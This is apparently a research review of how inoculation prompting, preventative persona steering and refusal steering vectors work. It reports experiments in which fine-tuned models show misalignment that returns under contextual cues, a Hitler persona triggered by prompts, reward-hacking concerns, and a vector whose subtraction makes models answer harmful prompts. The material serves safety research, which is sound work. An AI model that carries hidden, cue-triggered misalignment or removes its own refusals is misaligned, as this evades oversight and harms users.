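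They conclude that conditionalisation explains part of the benefit of inoculation prompting in at least some setups, but that when the method works well, it works mainly by genuine inoculation. They could not estimate how much each effect contributes. Their models were weaker than GPT-4.1, and each result came from a single training run, which may be why one of their irrelevant prompts worked on insecure code when Tan and colleagues' placebo did not.

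### Misalignment that returns with a cue

If a model has tied a trait to its training context, cues from that context should bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues, whose mixed training data produced misalignment under a coding prompt, found the same pattern without adding any instruction. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

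They then trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and tested it under that prompt. Misalignment returned, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the worked example, the model with the Spanish instruction and the model with the honey fact both produce Spanish whenever their training prompt is used again. An original model may also misbehave when a prompt tells it to be evil. It is therefore more informative to compare the trained model with the original under the same prompt.

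The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also brought out misaligned answers in the inoculated model, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that misalignment returned under the prompt "You write secure code." Neither prompt includes a request for misbehaviour, so the model must have learned something from the insecure code that still affects its answers on unrelated subjects.

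The same caution applies to an experiment by Joseph Bejjani that Dubiński and colleagues describe. In a small Llama model, how well a prompt prevented misalignment correlated almost perfectly with how strongly it triggered misalignment afterwards. Reduced pressure could also produce this pattern, because prompts that strongly elicit a trait from the original model should both inoculate well and elicit the trait again later.

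The most dramatic results came from training on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format, and Dubiński and colleagues asked for the same format in their tests. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs, but restoring the prompt during testing raised the rate to almost 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some runs to 90% in others.

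A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, suppressed the persona in every run. Only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. Conditionalisation therefore varies a lot with the prompt and even with the random seed. A developer who doesn't know what was in the training data has little chance of guessing all the cues that bring a trait back.

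### Whether the model has to understand its situation

Training tasks often have flaws that reward cheating, and a model that learns to exploit them may become deceptive elsewhere. Another explanation, the situational account, is that the instruction prevents this by accurately informing the model that the task is flawed, that the developers expect the model to exploit the flaw, and that doing so is compatible with behaving well in other settings.

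In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recommended inoculation prompting partly for these reasons. Dubiński and colleagues report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The evaluations did not include the training prompt, so this figure can't rule out conditionalisation.

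An older result seems to support the situational account. Training on insecure code did not make models broadly misaligned when the users in the data asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the standard questions were presented as class materials. A model trained on secure code almost never did. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. Honestly explaining the task does not reliably stop a model from learning conditional misalignment.

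Written reasoning might help a model connect the explanation with its behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that presented them as a game. Under that prompt, 18.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. This fell to 3.1% when the training data came from a reasoning model and included its reasoning, such as a note that the user wants an incorrect answer. The researchers suggest that the reasoning extends the inoculation. But the rate still fell to 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it, so about four-fifths of the improvement came without any written explanation of the situation.

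Another, simpler objection is that one of the best-studied inoculation prompts, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", does not accurately describe a model's training.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) removed the description. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train separately and attach to a model or remove. The team first trained an adapter on data that showed only the unwanted trait. They kept it attached and fixed while they trained a second adapter on the mixed data, then discarded the first and kept the second. The model received no information about its situation, but the first adapter was already supplying the unwanted trait while the second was trained.

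This worked across nine setups and five model families. On average, the simplest version suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did, but kept less of the wanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of its advantage in suppression is uncertain. A random adapter of the same size had little or no effect, so attaching just any adapter during training isn't enough. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both traits somewhat, possibly through conditionalisation, but suppressed the unwanted one much less than the proper adapter did.

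Supplying the trait during training is therefore enough to suppress it later, even if the model has no accurate view of its situation. This weakens the case for the situational account, but prompts could still sometimes work that way. A prompt and an adapter could have the same effect for different reasons, just as several interventions reproduced DPO's effect on toxicity. The adapter experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Understanding the task may matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model chooses its own strategies.

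One of the nine setups is also evidence that conditionalisation is not the whole explanation. Riché and colleagues tried to teach a model to write in capitals without also teaching it to write hate speech. The safety-trained model refused the inoculation prompt's request for hate speech, and the prompt failed to suppress the trait. If a fixed prompt were enough to confine whatever a model learns, it should have worked despite the refusals. The adapter did suppress hate speech, as expected if reduced pressure explains the effect.

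O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, reached a similar result using an invented token that initially meant nothing. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which the token refers to a "quarantine" mode, and AI systems misbehave in that mode but not elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine. Outside quarantine, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a matching model that had not seen the documents. The same system prompt did not reduce misalignment in a model that had never learned what quarantine meant.

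So the learned meaning of a prompt can matter a great deal. But the documents linked quarantine with misbehaviour and also explained that the misbehaviour served safety research, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect came from the association or from the model understanding the situation. Prompts similar to those used in training still brought back some misalignment, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to smaller and larger models in the same family.

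Adapters may be less prone to this problem because no prompt can bring the discarded weights back. In three setups, inoculation prompting left an unwanted trait that harmless prompts could trigger. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this kind in those setups after using the simplest adapter, and an automated search for harmful prompts found none either. They call this search weak evidence because a trigger could exist that neither method tried.

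### Internal evidence from hidden states

All the evidence for conditionalisation so far comes from model outputs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, by Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, looks for a corresponding pattern in the activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on five sets of harmful advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. On average, the five models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

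Kwon and colleagues tested 18 system prompts in all, from "You give bad advice" to "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant." For each prompt t, they calculated

a(t) = average over questions q of cos( h(q, t), μ )

Here h(q, t) is the activation at the last token before the model begins its answer, and μ is the average activation at that point over the training examples, with the inoculation prompt included. The score is high when a prompt puts the model in a state similar to its state during training. The questions used for this score differed from those used to measure misalignment, so the wording of individual questions could not create the correlation.

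The rank correlation between this score and the misalignment rate was 0.89. When a separate language model scored how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt, the correlation was 0.67. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the two correlations were 0.77 and 0.51, respectively. These results fit conditionalisation, because a prompt can differ in wording from the inoculation prompt but still put the model in a similar state.

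Kwon and colleagues don't show that the similar state causes the misalignment. A request for bad advice could change the activations and separately cause misaligned answers through another part of the model. The original Qwen might also give worse answers under the highest-scoring prompts because it follows instructions. They measured the original model's misalignment under some of the prompts, but calculated the correlation from the trained models' total rates rather than from the increase over the original, so a high correlation could partly reflect the model following instructions. They describe their results as correlational and call for causal experiments.

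The choice of layer makes the comparison with text similarity less fair. Kwon and colleagues calculated the correlation at every layer and selected the layer with the highest, which was layer 16 for misalignment in the 7B model. Chance raises some of these correlations and lowers others, so the highest is likely to overstate the true relationship. Text similarity involved no such choice. One caption says the layer comparison used held-out prompts, which would reduce the problem, but the paper lists only one set of prompts for each behaviour.

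With only 18 prompts, chance could affect the correlations substantially. A single ordinary correlation of 0.89 on 18 points would have a rough 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.96, and one of 0.67 would have an interval of 0.30 to 0.87. The real uncertainty differs somewhat, because Kwon and colleagues averaged over five datasets and used the same prompts for both measures. The prompts were also hand-picked, and adding a few obviously evil or harmless ones could raise either correlation.

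A second experiment gave a much larger difference. Kwon and colleagues trained models on answers in capitals, with an instruction to capitalise, and tested which prompts brought the capitals back. In the smaller model, the return of capitals had a correlation of 0.90 with hidden-state similarity and −0.24 with text similarity. Choosing the best layer is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But several prompts, such as "Do not write in uppercase", concern the same topic as the inoculation prompt and ask for the opposite. These prompts may well score high on text similarity, which would put that measure at a disadvantage. The best layer was also near the output, where the activation may already encode that the first word will be in capitals, which would make capitals easier to predict.

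Researchers could test the causal claim by activation patching. They would copy the internal state produced by the inoculation prompt into a run with an empty system prompt, check whether misalignment rises, and repeat this in the original model. A rise only in the inoculated model would be evidence that training had tied misalignment to that state. Because a layer might look best by chance, they could choose which layer to patch using one set of prompts and report the result on another.

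## How preventative steering changes the training signal

In preventative steering, developers add a vector for a bad trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The finished model shows less of the trait than one fine-tuned on the same data without the vector. Inoculation prompting instead uses an instruction to supply the trait during training. The two methods can produce almost the same test scores, but gradients measured during training suggest that they work differently.

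### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction that stands for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors and preventative steering in 2025. To get a vector for evil, researchers ask a model the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers keep only the questions where the first prompt produced an evil answer and the second did not. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

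v = average h(evil answers) − average h(helpful answers)

During fine-tuning, they replace the activation h(t) of every token t at a chosen layer with

h(t) + ε·v

where ε sets the strength of the steering. The vector stays fixed while training adjusts the model's weights.

There are two common explanations of why preventative steering works. One is that the vector already supplies the trait, so training never has to put it into the weights (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*). The other is that the weights move away from the trait to compensate for the vector (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*).

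Suppose that evil text is easiest to predict when the activations lie one unit further along v than they do in the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning will then push them one unit in that direction. If steering adds exactly one unit during training, fine-tuning won't move the activations along v, and they will return to their original position when the vector is removed. If steering adds two units, the activations overshoot, and training pushes the model's own activations one unit the other way, so without the vector the model is further from evil than the original.

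### Two defences with similar scores

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 4,681 malicious answers to ordinary questions. In one example, a user asks how to help people become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating them. They then asked each model 20 questions, sampled ten answers to each, and had a judge score how evil each answer was from 0 to 100. They report the average score rather than the share of evil answers.

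To compare the two defences fairly, they need to be about equally strong. Steering gets stronger as ε rises, while inoculation gets weaker as the researchers rotate among more prompts during training. To match them, Grant and colleagues put all the training answers in capitals and measured how much of this harmless habit each defence also blocked. They chose three inoculation prompts, the smallest number that let the model learn at least half of the capitalisation, and ε = 2, the steering strength that came closest to the same result. On the questions used for matching, the average evil score was 37.5 with steering, 31.5 with inoculation and 91.9 with no defence.

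Despite these similar scores, the methods gave very different results when Grant and colleagues started from a model that was already evil, with a score of 91.7, and trained it further on the same data. Steering at the matched strength lowered the score by 61 points compared with further training without a defence. No set of one to ten inoculation prompts lowered it by more than 1.6 points.

The difference between steering and inoculation was smaller for models that started with lower evil scores. Steering reduced a starting score of 34.3 to 2.1, while six inoculation prompts, each used alone, reduced it to 25.5 on average. Single prompts worked even better on models that had learned the trait through less training. So inoculation can reduce an existing trait, but much less than steering.

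### The gradient cosine

Grant and colleagues looked for the cause of this difference in the training signal. They measured whether training on evil text pushes the model's activations towards the evil vector or away from it:

1. Give the original model an evil training answer and calculate the loss L, which is higher the worse the model predicts each next token.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's activation at layer 20. The negative of this gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would lower the loss fastest.
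3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between that direction and the evil vector.
4. Average the result over the tokens after the prompt and over 200 training examples.
5. Repeat with the steering vector added, or with the inoculation prompts included.

In symbols,

C = average over tokens t of cos( −∂L/∂h(t), v )

The training signal is amplifying (it favours more activation along v) when C is positive and attenuating when C is negative.

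Without a defence, C was 0.0122, so the evil data pushed the model towards the evil vector. With steering, C was −0.0214, so the data pushed it away. With inoculation, C was 0.0023, close to zero. These numbers are small partly because activations have thousands of dimensions, and most pairs of directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular.

Adding a random vector of the same length served as a control and also made training push back along that random direction, as adding any vector might. But the evil data had not been pushing the model in that direction, and the push towards the evil vector hardly changed. This could explain why random vectors do not protect the model.

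Training changes weights rather than activations, so an activation gradient doesn't show exactly what the model will learn. Grant and colleagues therefore updated the weights once on each of 100 examples and measured how the activations moved. Compared with an ordinary update, steering turned the movement at layer 20 away from the evil vector in every example, and inoculation did so in 93%.

The finished models also fit the overshooting explanation. With no defence in place, the steered model's activations along the evil vector were 7.0 units below the original model's, while the inoculated model's were 2.2 units above and the undefended model's were 5.7 above. In the steered run, the reversed push was strongest at the start and had mostly faded by the end (from −0.0226 to −0.0040), as expected if the weights had gradually compensated for the vector.

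### Changing the gradient directly

The measurements so far are correlational. To test whether the direction of the push matters, Grant and colleagues changed it during training. If g is the negative gradient for one token, its component along the evil vector is

s = g · v / ‖v‖

To attenuate, they replaced s with −|s|, so that the component never pointed towards evil. To amplify, they replaced s with |s|, and to neutralise, they set s to zero. They did this for every token at the output of all 28 layers and left the rest of the gradient unchanged. They trained for one pass through the data instead of the usual three, so the scores differ from those in the main comparison.

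| Defence during training | Unchanged gradient | Attenuated | Amplified | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the component to attenuate almost completely stopped an undefended model from becoming evil. When the same was done along a random direction, the model still reached an evil score of 91.5. Forcing the component to amplify made a model evil even when it trained on harmless answers, raising its score from 0 to 97.7. The direction of this component can therefore control whether the model learns the trait.

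This gradient component doesn't necessarily account for all of steering's protection. Steering lowered the score by 66.4 points with an unchanged gradient and by 46.4 points with the component neutralised, so about 30% of its effect depended on the component. Attenuation alone lowered the score by 89.5 points, or 135% of steering's effect. As with the neurons in the DPO experiments, a share above 100% suggests that the test differs from the intervention it is meant to explain. Here the test forced the component's sign for every token at every layer, whereas steering adds a vector at only one layer and reverses the push on average.

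The 30% figure may also be too low. Neutralising removes the push away from evil, but it doesn't restore the push towards evil that the undefended model would have received. Adding that push back into the steered run would better test how much the steering depends on the reversal.

The results for inoculation are clearer. Inoculation moves the component close to zero, but this shift is neither enough to protect the model nor necessary for the protection. Setting the component to zero in an undefended model barely reduced the evil score, and doing so in an inoculated model left the defence intact. Without these tests, a reader could easily have concluded from the shift that inoculation is a weaker form of steering.

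Some of these interventions also damaged the model. In the undefended model trained on evil data, amplification cut the coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0. Attenuation left it at 81.8 after one pass, but after three passes the model wrote gibberish and scored 0 for both coherence and evil, since gibberish has no evil content. The activations had moved more than 800 units along the evil vector, compared with about 7 under ordinary steering. Steering at a strength of 100 caused the same kind of collapse. Grant and colleagues therefore use the forced-gradient experiments only to establish the direction of the effect early in training.

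### Testing "explaining away" against the loss

The explanation in which the vector or prompt supplies the trait is also known as explaining away. Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a mathematical version of it for inoculation prompting. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives the response y to the prompt x, and q(y | x) the probability that the training data favour. Apart from a term that is the same for every response, the reward implied by the data is

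r = β·log( q(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where β is a constant. The instruction s changes the original model's log-probability for the response by

A = log π₀(y | x, s) − log π₀(y | x)

The remaining reward that training has to fit is then r − β·A. Suppose a cruel answer is ten times as likely in the training data as under the original model. If an instruction to be cruel already makes that answer eight times as likely, training only has to raise its probability by a further factor of 1.25.

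This explanation predicts that a defence should lower the loss on evil text before training begins, because the model should find the text less surprising. Grant and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring the original model's average loss per token:

| Added to the original model | Average loss on evil answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 |
| Evil inoculation prompts | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 |
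| Evil vector, ε = 2 | 3.968 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |

The inoculation prompts made each token about 41% more likely on average, as explaining away predicts, while steering made each token about 23% less likely. Weaker steering did lower the loss, which was lowest at ε = 0.75, but stronger steering protected the model better. The evil score fell from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. So steering doesn't need to lower the average loss to protect the model. Raising the loss isn't enough to protect it either, since the random vector raised the loss by almost as much and gave no protection.

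The average covers every token of the answer, including words such as "the" that have little to do with evil. Steering might still make the evil words easier to predict while making the rest harder. Grant and colleagues leave this question to future work. The inoculation prompts lowered the loss, but nobody changed the loss separately to test whether the lower loss protects the model.

*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports a result that is also hard to reconcile with explaining away alone. They fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, neither of which teaches sycophancy or hallucination. Steering against each trait during fine-tuning still reduced its score from the original model's low level to about zero. Harmless data give a vector little to explain away, but training can still counteract a vector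 that pushes a trait beyond its level in the data.

### The link between loss and gradient

The rise in loss and the reversed gradient may look like two separate findings about steering, but they are closely related. Steering adds ε·v to every token's activation, so a small increase in ε moves all the activations along v. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dε = sum over tokens t of ∂L/∂h(t) · v

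This sum is negative while training pushes towards v on balance, so more steering lowers the loss. When the push reverses, the sum becomes positive and more steering raises the loss, so the loss is lowest where the push changes direction. C is only an approximate guide to that point because it weights every token equally, regardless of the size of its gradient.

Grant and colleagues checked this on the original model. The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and C changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. When they included the inoculation prompts, the minimum moved to 0.25, because the prompts had already done part of what was needed to fit the data. In all 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt that they tested, C changed sign within 0.41 of the ε that minimised the loss.

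The rise in loss is therefore not independent evidence for the reversed gradient, but the link between them explains why steering works so much better than inoculation on a model that is already evil. That model predicts evil text well, so a prompt can't make the text much less surprising. In a model trained on moderately evil answers, the training signal along the evil vector had already changed from 0.0141 to −0.0039. Steering adds more of the trait than the text requires, whatever the starting point, so it still shifts the signal, which fell to −0.0414 in the same model.

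### Where the gradient shift fails to predict protection

Grant and colleagues repeated the measurements with other traits and models. The table gives some of the results. Each score measures the trait named in its row, and all rows except the last are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Trait | C, undefended → steered | Undefended score | Score with steering | Score with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
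| Evil | 0.0122 → −0.0214 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0013 → −0.0233 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination | 0.0090 → −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Talking like a pirate | 0.0233 → −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speaking Spanish | 0.0011 → 0.0015 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0034 → −0.0646 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

Steering strongly reversed the gradient for hallucination but barely prevented the trait. For Spanish, it prevented the trait completely without reversing the gradient. Grant and colleagues attribute the Spanish result to an unlucky choice of steering strength. Near ε = 2, the loss briefly stops rising as steering increases, so the average push is close to zero. At strengths of 1.5 and 3, the gradient did reverse. Sycophancy is a different kind of exception, because undefended training initially pushed slightly away from the sycophancy vector, yet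 the model became highly sycophantic.

The size of the shift also poorly predicts how well the model is protected. Steering reversed the gradient more strongly in Llama than in Qwen, but protected Llama less. In Llama, inoculation worked far better than steering, with a much smaller shift.

The measurement correctly predicted some results before any fine-tuning. Adding the evil vector made the training signal strongly attenuating for both evil and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy vector did so only for sycophancy. After training, strong steering with the evil vector had reduced learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector had reduced learned evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. Grant and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine as a low-compute preliminary check that doesn't guarantee protection.

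One reason for its limited accuracy may be that the evil vector captures only a small part of how steering changes the gradient. By their calculation, at most about 8% of the squared size of that change at layer 20 lies along the vector. The rest could also affect what the model learns.

They also tried to imitate inoculation with steering. They measured how the inoculation prompts shift the average activation at each layer, then used these shifts as steering vectors at all layers. The resulting model had an evil score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for real inoculation. With a single prompt, the scores were 2.6 for the imitation and 1.7 for real inoculation. But the imitation's gradients had an average cosine similarity of only 0.43 with those of real inoculation, lower than the 0.67 for a model with no defence. Two methods can thus protect a model about equally well while giving it quite different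 training signals. This imitation adds a full shift again at every layer, so a more careful version might match real inoculation better.

### Irrelevant prompts and conditionalisation

If inoculation worked only by tying the trait to a cue in the training prompt, an irrelevant sentence should work as well as a request for evil. Riché and Warncke had found that irrelevant prompts suppress traits in several setups, but such prompts had little effect in Grant and colleagues' experiments. Models trained with a fact about bananas or the speed of light, or with an instruction to be neutral, kept at least 92% of the evil score of models trained without a defence.

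Grant and colleagues do not rule out that conditionalisation plays a part. They had trained and tested their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 in the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 in the inoculated one, but by only 6.7 points in the undefended model. So most of the evil that remained after either defence appeared only under the system prompt used in training. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have thought that both defences worked almost perfectly.

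Fixed inoculation prompts also suppressed habits they did not mention. When the training answers were both evil and in capitals, a fixed request for evil left only 2% of the capitalisation, and a fixed request for capitals left only 18% of the evil score. Conditionalisation predicts both results. Rotating among three prompts made the effect more selective. Rotated requests for evil left 51% of the capitalisation, and rotated requests for capitals left 80% of the evil score.

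The number of prompts may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The evil score after training was 1.7 with one fixed prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. In a similar experiment on sycophancy, the training signal under a set of prompts started within the range for single prompts, but the set protected the model much less. This is difficult to explain if only the amount of the trait each prompt supplies at each step matters. Grant and colleagues suggest that a prompt has to stay the same from step to step, which would also help the model learn it as a cue.

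Other details of training also matter. Tan and colleagues found that a request for Spanish suppresses Spanish while the model still learns to write in capitals. Grant and colleagues first found that the same request suppressed both, but their training loss included the user's words as well as the model's answers. On translated Spanish answers, the share of capitalisation that survived rose from 35% to 92% when the loss counted only the model's answers, and to 98% when Grant and colleagues also copied the rest of Tan and colleagues' procedure. On Spanish answers that the model had written itself, the same procedure preserved only 58% of the capitalisation.

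Even with that procedure, a request for capital letters still suppressed Spanish, contrary to what Tan and colleagues had reported. Grant and colleagues could not explain why. At least in these setups, Grant and colleagues' results rule out the idea that any fixed cue is enough, but an association with a relevant prompt could still explain part of the protection.

### Side effects on refusals and learning

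A persona vector may affect more than the trait it is named after. Chen and Arditi first tested for side effects on knowledge by teaching a model 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Steering brought hallucination back to its original level but lowered accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 79%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not fall.

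In their 2026 audit, Tang and colleagues also measured how often models comply with harmful requests, using the standard HarmBench set. They fine-tuned three models on data that induces hallucination and increased the steering strength from 0 to 3. The share of successful attacks fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination scores stayed at 70 or above, and coherence and MMLU accuracy barely changed. So the vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination, and the usual tests would not have shown this.

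This change made the models safer, but part of the improvement probably came from undoing damage caused by the fine-tuning data. Llama's attack success rate was 61% after fine-tuning on the hallucination data and 8% after fine-tuning on data that teach sycophancy. The hallucination data seem to weaken refusals, and steering may counteract this.

Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects. In Llama, successful attacks on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest, another test, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench results did not change overall, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run without confidence intervals, so the small differences may be noise. The large drops after steering against hallucination appeared in all three models and are more convincing.

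Kaczér and colleagues found a more surprising side effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, while adding an evil vector. Accuracy averaged over five runs was 48.9% with steering and 40.7% without it. They suggest that the vector may act as a regulariser, discouraging the model from fitting its training examples too closely, but they say that the reason is unclear and that the gain may be an artefact of their setup. Training with a random vector of the same length would show whether the gain depends on the evil direction.

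Random vectors did not protect against evil, so a general regularising effect would not explain the protection. Such an effect could still contribute to the loss of other habits at high strengths. In Grant and colleagues' capitalisation test, raising ε from 2 to 3 lowered the evil score from 32.5 to 18.4 but also cut the share of capital letters in the answers from 58% to 12%.

Kaczér and colleagues also found that steering can stop a model from learning its intended task. When they fine-tuned on bad legal advice, steering with an evil vector reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 25.3% to 1.0%, but bad answers to new legal questions, which the training was meant to teach, also fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. With insecure code, the model still learned the narrow task almost fully. The worst results came from reinforcement learning on school maths problems, where ordinary training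 raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With a weak evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%. Training with an inoculation prompt still raised accuracy to 91%.

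## How steering vectors change refusal

Preventative steering uses a vector only during training. More often, developers steer the finished model while it runs, and refusal is the usual test case. If adding a vector makes a model refuse more and subtracting it makes the model refuse less, this suggests that the vector represents the concept of refusal. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction was enough to increase or decrease refusal, and much later work builds on that result.

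The behaviour alone fits other explanations, though. A vector could also raise refusals by making the model classify harmless requests as dangerous, or by disrupting the model so much that it outputs a stock apology. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to trace the vector's effect through the network and check what else it changes.

### Tracing the vector through the network

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering vectors change refusal in three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They made a refusal vector from the difference in average activations between 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones. Gemma normally answered 99% of harmless prompts, but it answered 0% when this vector was added. Subtracting the vector raised its rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts from 0% to 80%.

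Cheng and colleagues had to adapt activation patching, because their runs differ in the steering and not in the prompt, and because a refusal is many words long:

1. Generate a response with steering.
2. Run the model over that response with and without steering, and keep the positions where the two runs would choose different next tokens.
3. For each connection between two components, estimate how far copying its steered value into the unsteered run would shift the prediction towards the steered token.
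4. Average these estimates over all positions and responses, then build a circuit, or connected part of the network, from the connections that matter most.

Qwen has almost 200,000 such connections, so patching them one at a time would take too long. Cheng and colleagues approximated the effect of a connection from component u to component v as

effect ≈ (u − u*) · average over i = 1 to 10 of ∂m/∂v at steering strength i/10

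Here u and u* are the first component's output with and without steering, m is the score of the steered token minus the score of the unsteered one, and ∂m/∂v is the derivative of m with respect to the second component's input. Cheng and colleagues then tested each circuit by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value, and used the change in m to calculate the share of the steering effect that the circuit explained. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to explain 85% of the effect, and the remaining connections alone explained almost none of it. They used the same two prompt sets to find the circuits and to score them, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. The 85% also refers to preferences between next tokens, not to the share of refusals the circuit would produce.

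The analysis was repeated in Gemma and Llama with two vectors that were trained rather than averaged. One was trained to make responses that show the desired behaviour more likely, and the other was trained on pairs of better and worse responses. These two vectors and the averaged one point in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, whereas a random circuit of twice the size carried less than 10%. The vectors were not fully independent, since some of the training responses came from models steered with the averaged vector, and all three were applied at the same layer. Still, vectors with fairly different directions can evidently change refusal through much the same part of a network.

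### What attention heads write

An attention head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. It then computes a value from each of those tokens and adds a weighted average of the values to the residual stream. Cheng and colleagues steered the models while holding one part of the computation, such as the scores or the values, at its unsteered state. The table gives the resulting loss of steering effect in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

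| What the vector could not affect | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 6.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| Attention values | 66.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Attention values, direct effect only | 46.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| MLP layers, direct effect only | 46.3 | 44.0 | 45.2 |

Cheng and colleagues report that freezing every attention score reduced performance by 8.83% on average, about a tenth of the full steering effect, which averages about 89 points. Freezing the values removed more than 70% of the effect. As with the neuron groups in the DPO experiments, these losses add up to more than the whole effect because the parts depend on one another.

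The small role of the attention scores follows partly from how the researchers steered. They added the same vector s at every token. If aⱼ is the weight a head gives to token j, xⱼ is the activation there and W is the matrix that turns activations into the head's output, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

Σ aⱼW(xⱼ + s) = Σ aⱼWxⱼ + Ws,

because the weights add up to 1. The head writes Ws wherever it looks. Steering at only one token would not have this property, and attention scores might then matter more.

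The vector Ws can also be easier to interpret than s. When Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to one of the trained Gemma vectors, the top tokens were fragments such as "httphttps". After the same vector passed through individual heads, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". One head wrote the opposite of harm-related words, so part of the network counteracted the steering. The researchers picked their examples from each head's top 20 tokens, so the lists look tidier than the full output. The 47-point loss when they removed these written vectors is better evidence that the vectors matter.

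Cheng and colleagues ranked the entries of a refusal vector by their estimated effect on the output, then set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. The vector kept most of its effect after losing about 85% of its entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In Llama, keeping only nine of the averaged vector's 3,072 entries lowered attack success on a separate test by about 5%. But in Gemma, dropping a random 40% of the entries, or the smallest 80%, also weakened the effect only slightly. Much of the vector is therefore redundant, and more than one small set of entries may be enough to produce most of the effect.

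These experiments confirm that the vector changes refusal through specific parts of the network, so a general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. They also refine the single-direction account, since several directions can change refusal, mainly through the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one layer of each model, and did not examine the MLP layers closely.

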